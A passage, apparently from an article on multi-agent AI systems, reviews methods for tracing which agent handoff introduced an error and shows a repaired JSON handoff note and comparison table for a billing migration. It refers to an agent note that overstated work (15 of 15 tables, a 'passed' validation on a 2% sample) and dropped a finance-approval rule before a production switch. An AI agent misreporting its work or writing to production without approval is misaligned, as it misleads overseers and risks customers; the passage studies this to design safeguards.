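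*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how each receiver used its information. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Tracing the flow of information would connect these steps but wouldn't show which one introduced the error.

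BLADE labels selected handoffs by whether the receiver used its source faithfully, misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one. These labels improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues tested them. Tracing information without these labels gave mixed results. Checking every possible handoff was seldom worthwhile, since checking a selection 13% to 23% as large worked at least as well on three sets.

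Some of the measured error may come from the answer keys. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) notes that people often disagree about which step caused a failure. A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the dataset has 12,326 such runs. However, inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

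All these methods start from a run that somebody knows has failed. They could help a developer investigate the billing migration after a customer complained, but they wouldn't have stopped the switch.

### The billing note, repaired

The original note reported 15 migrated tables and a passed validation, and told the receiver to switch production. A repaired version could look like this:

```json
{
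  "status": "in progress",
  "tables": {
    "required": 15,
    "migrated": 14,
    "evidence": "log step 212"
  },
  "refund_validation": {
    "checked": "2% sample",
    "mismatches": 0,
    "not_checked": "98%",
    "evidence": "log step 230"
  },
  "constraints": [
    {
      "rule": "Write nothing to production before the finance department approves.",
      "source": "original instructions",
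      "stop": true,
      "approval": "not given",
      "approver": "finance department",
      "allowed_now": "request approval"
    }
  ],
  "next_step": "migrate the last table, check the remaining refunds and request approval"
}
```

The count now has a total beside it and a link to its evidence. The validation field can record a partial result, so the sender no longer has to choose between "passed" and "failed". A program copies the rule from the instructions. The other constraint fields follow the four parts of a blocker that Sun and colleagues restored in their damaged notes.

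| What the original note lost | Compare with the record | Compare with the world | Copy and enforce the rule | Ask the sender |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Only 14 tables migrated | Yes, from the migration log | Yes, by counting the tables | No | Yes, if the sender recounts |
| Only 2% of refunds checked | Yes, from the validation log | No, but checking the rest removes the need for the caveat | No | Yes, if asked how many it checked |
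| Finance must approve first | Only with a list of rules from the instructions | No | Yes | Yes, if asked about conditions and the sender still has the rule |

No single column is certain to cover all three losses. Comparing the note with both the log and the original instructions comes closest, and a block on production writes protects customers if that comparison fails. The block should check for the approval in finance's own system when an agent requests the switch. The note's "not given" was true when the sender wrote it, but finance may have approved since, and a later note that reads "given" could be wrong.
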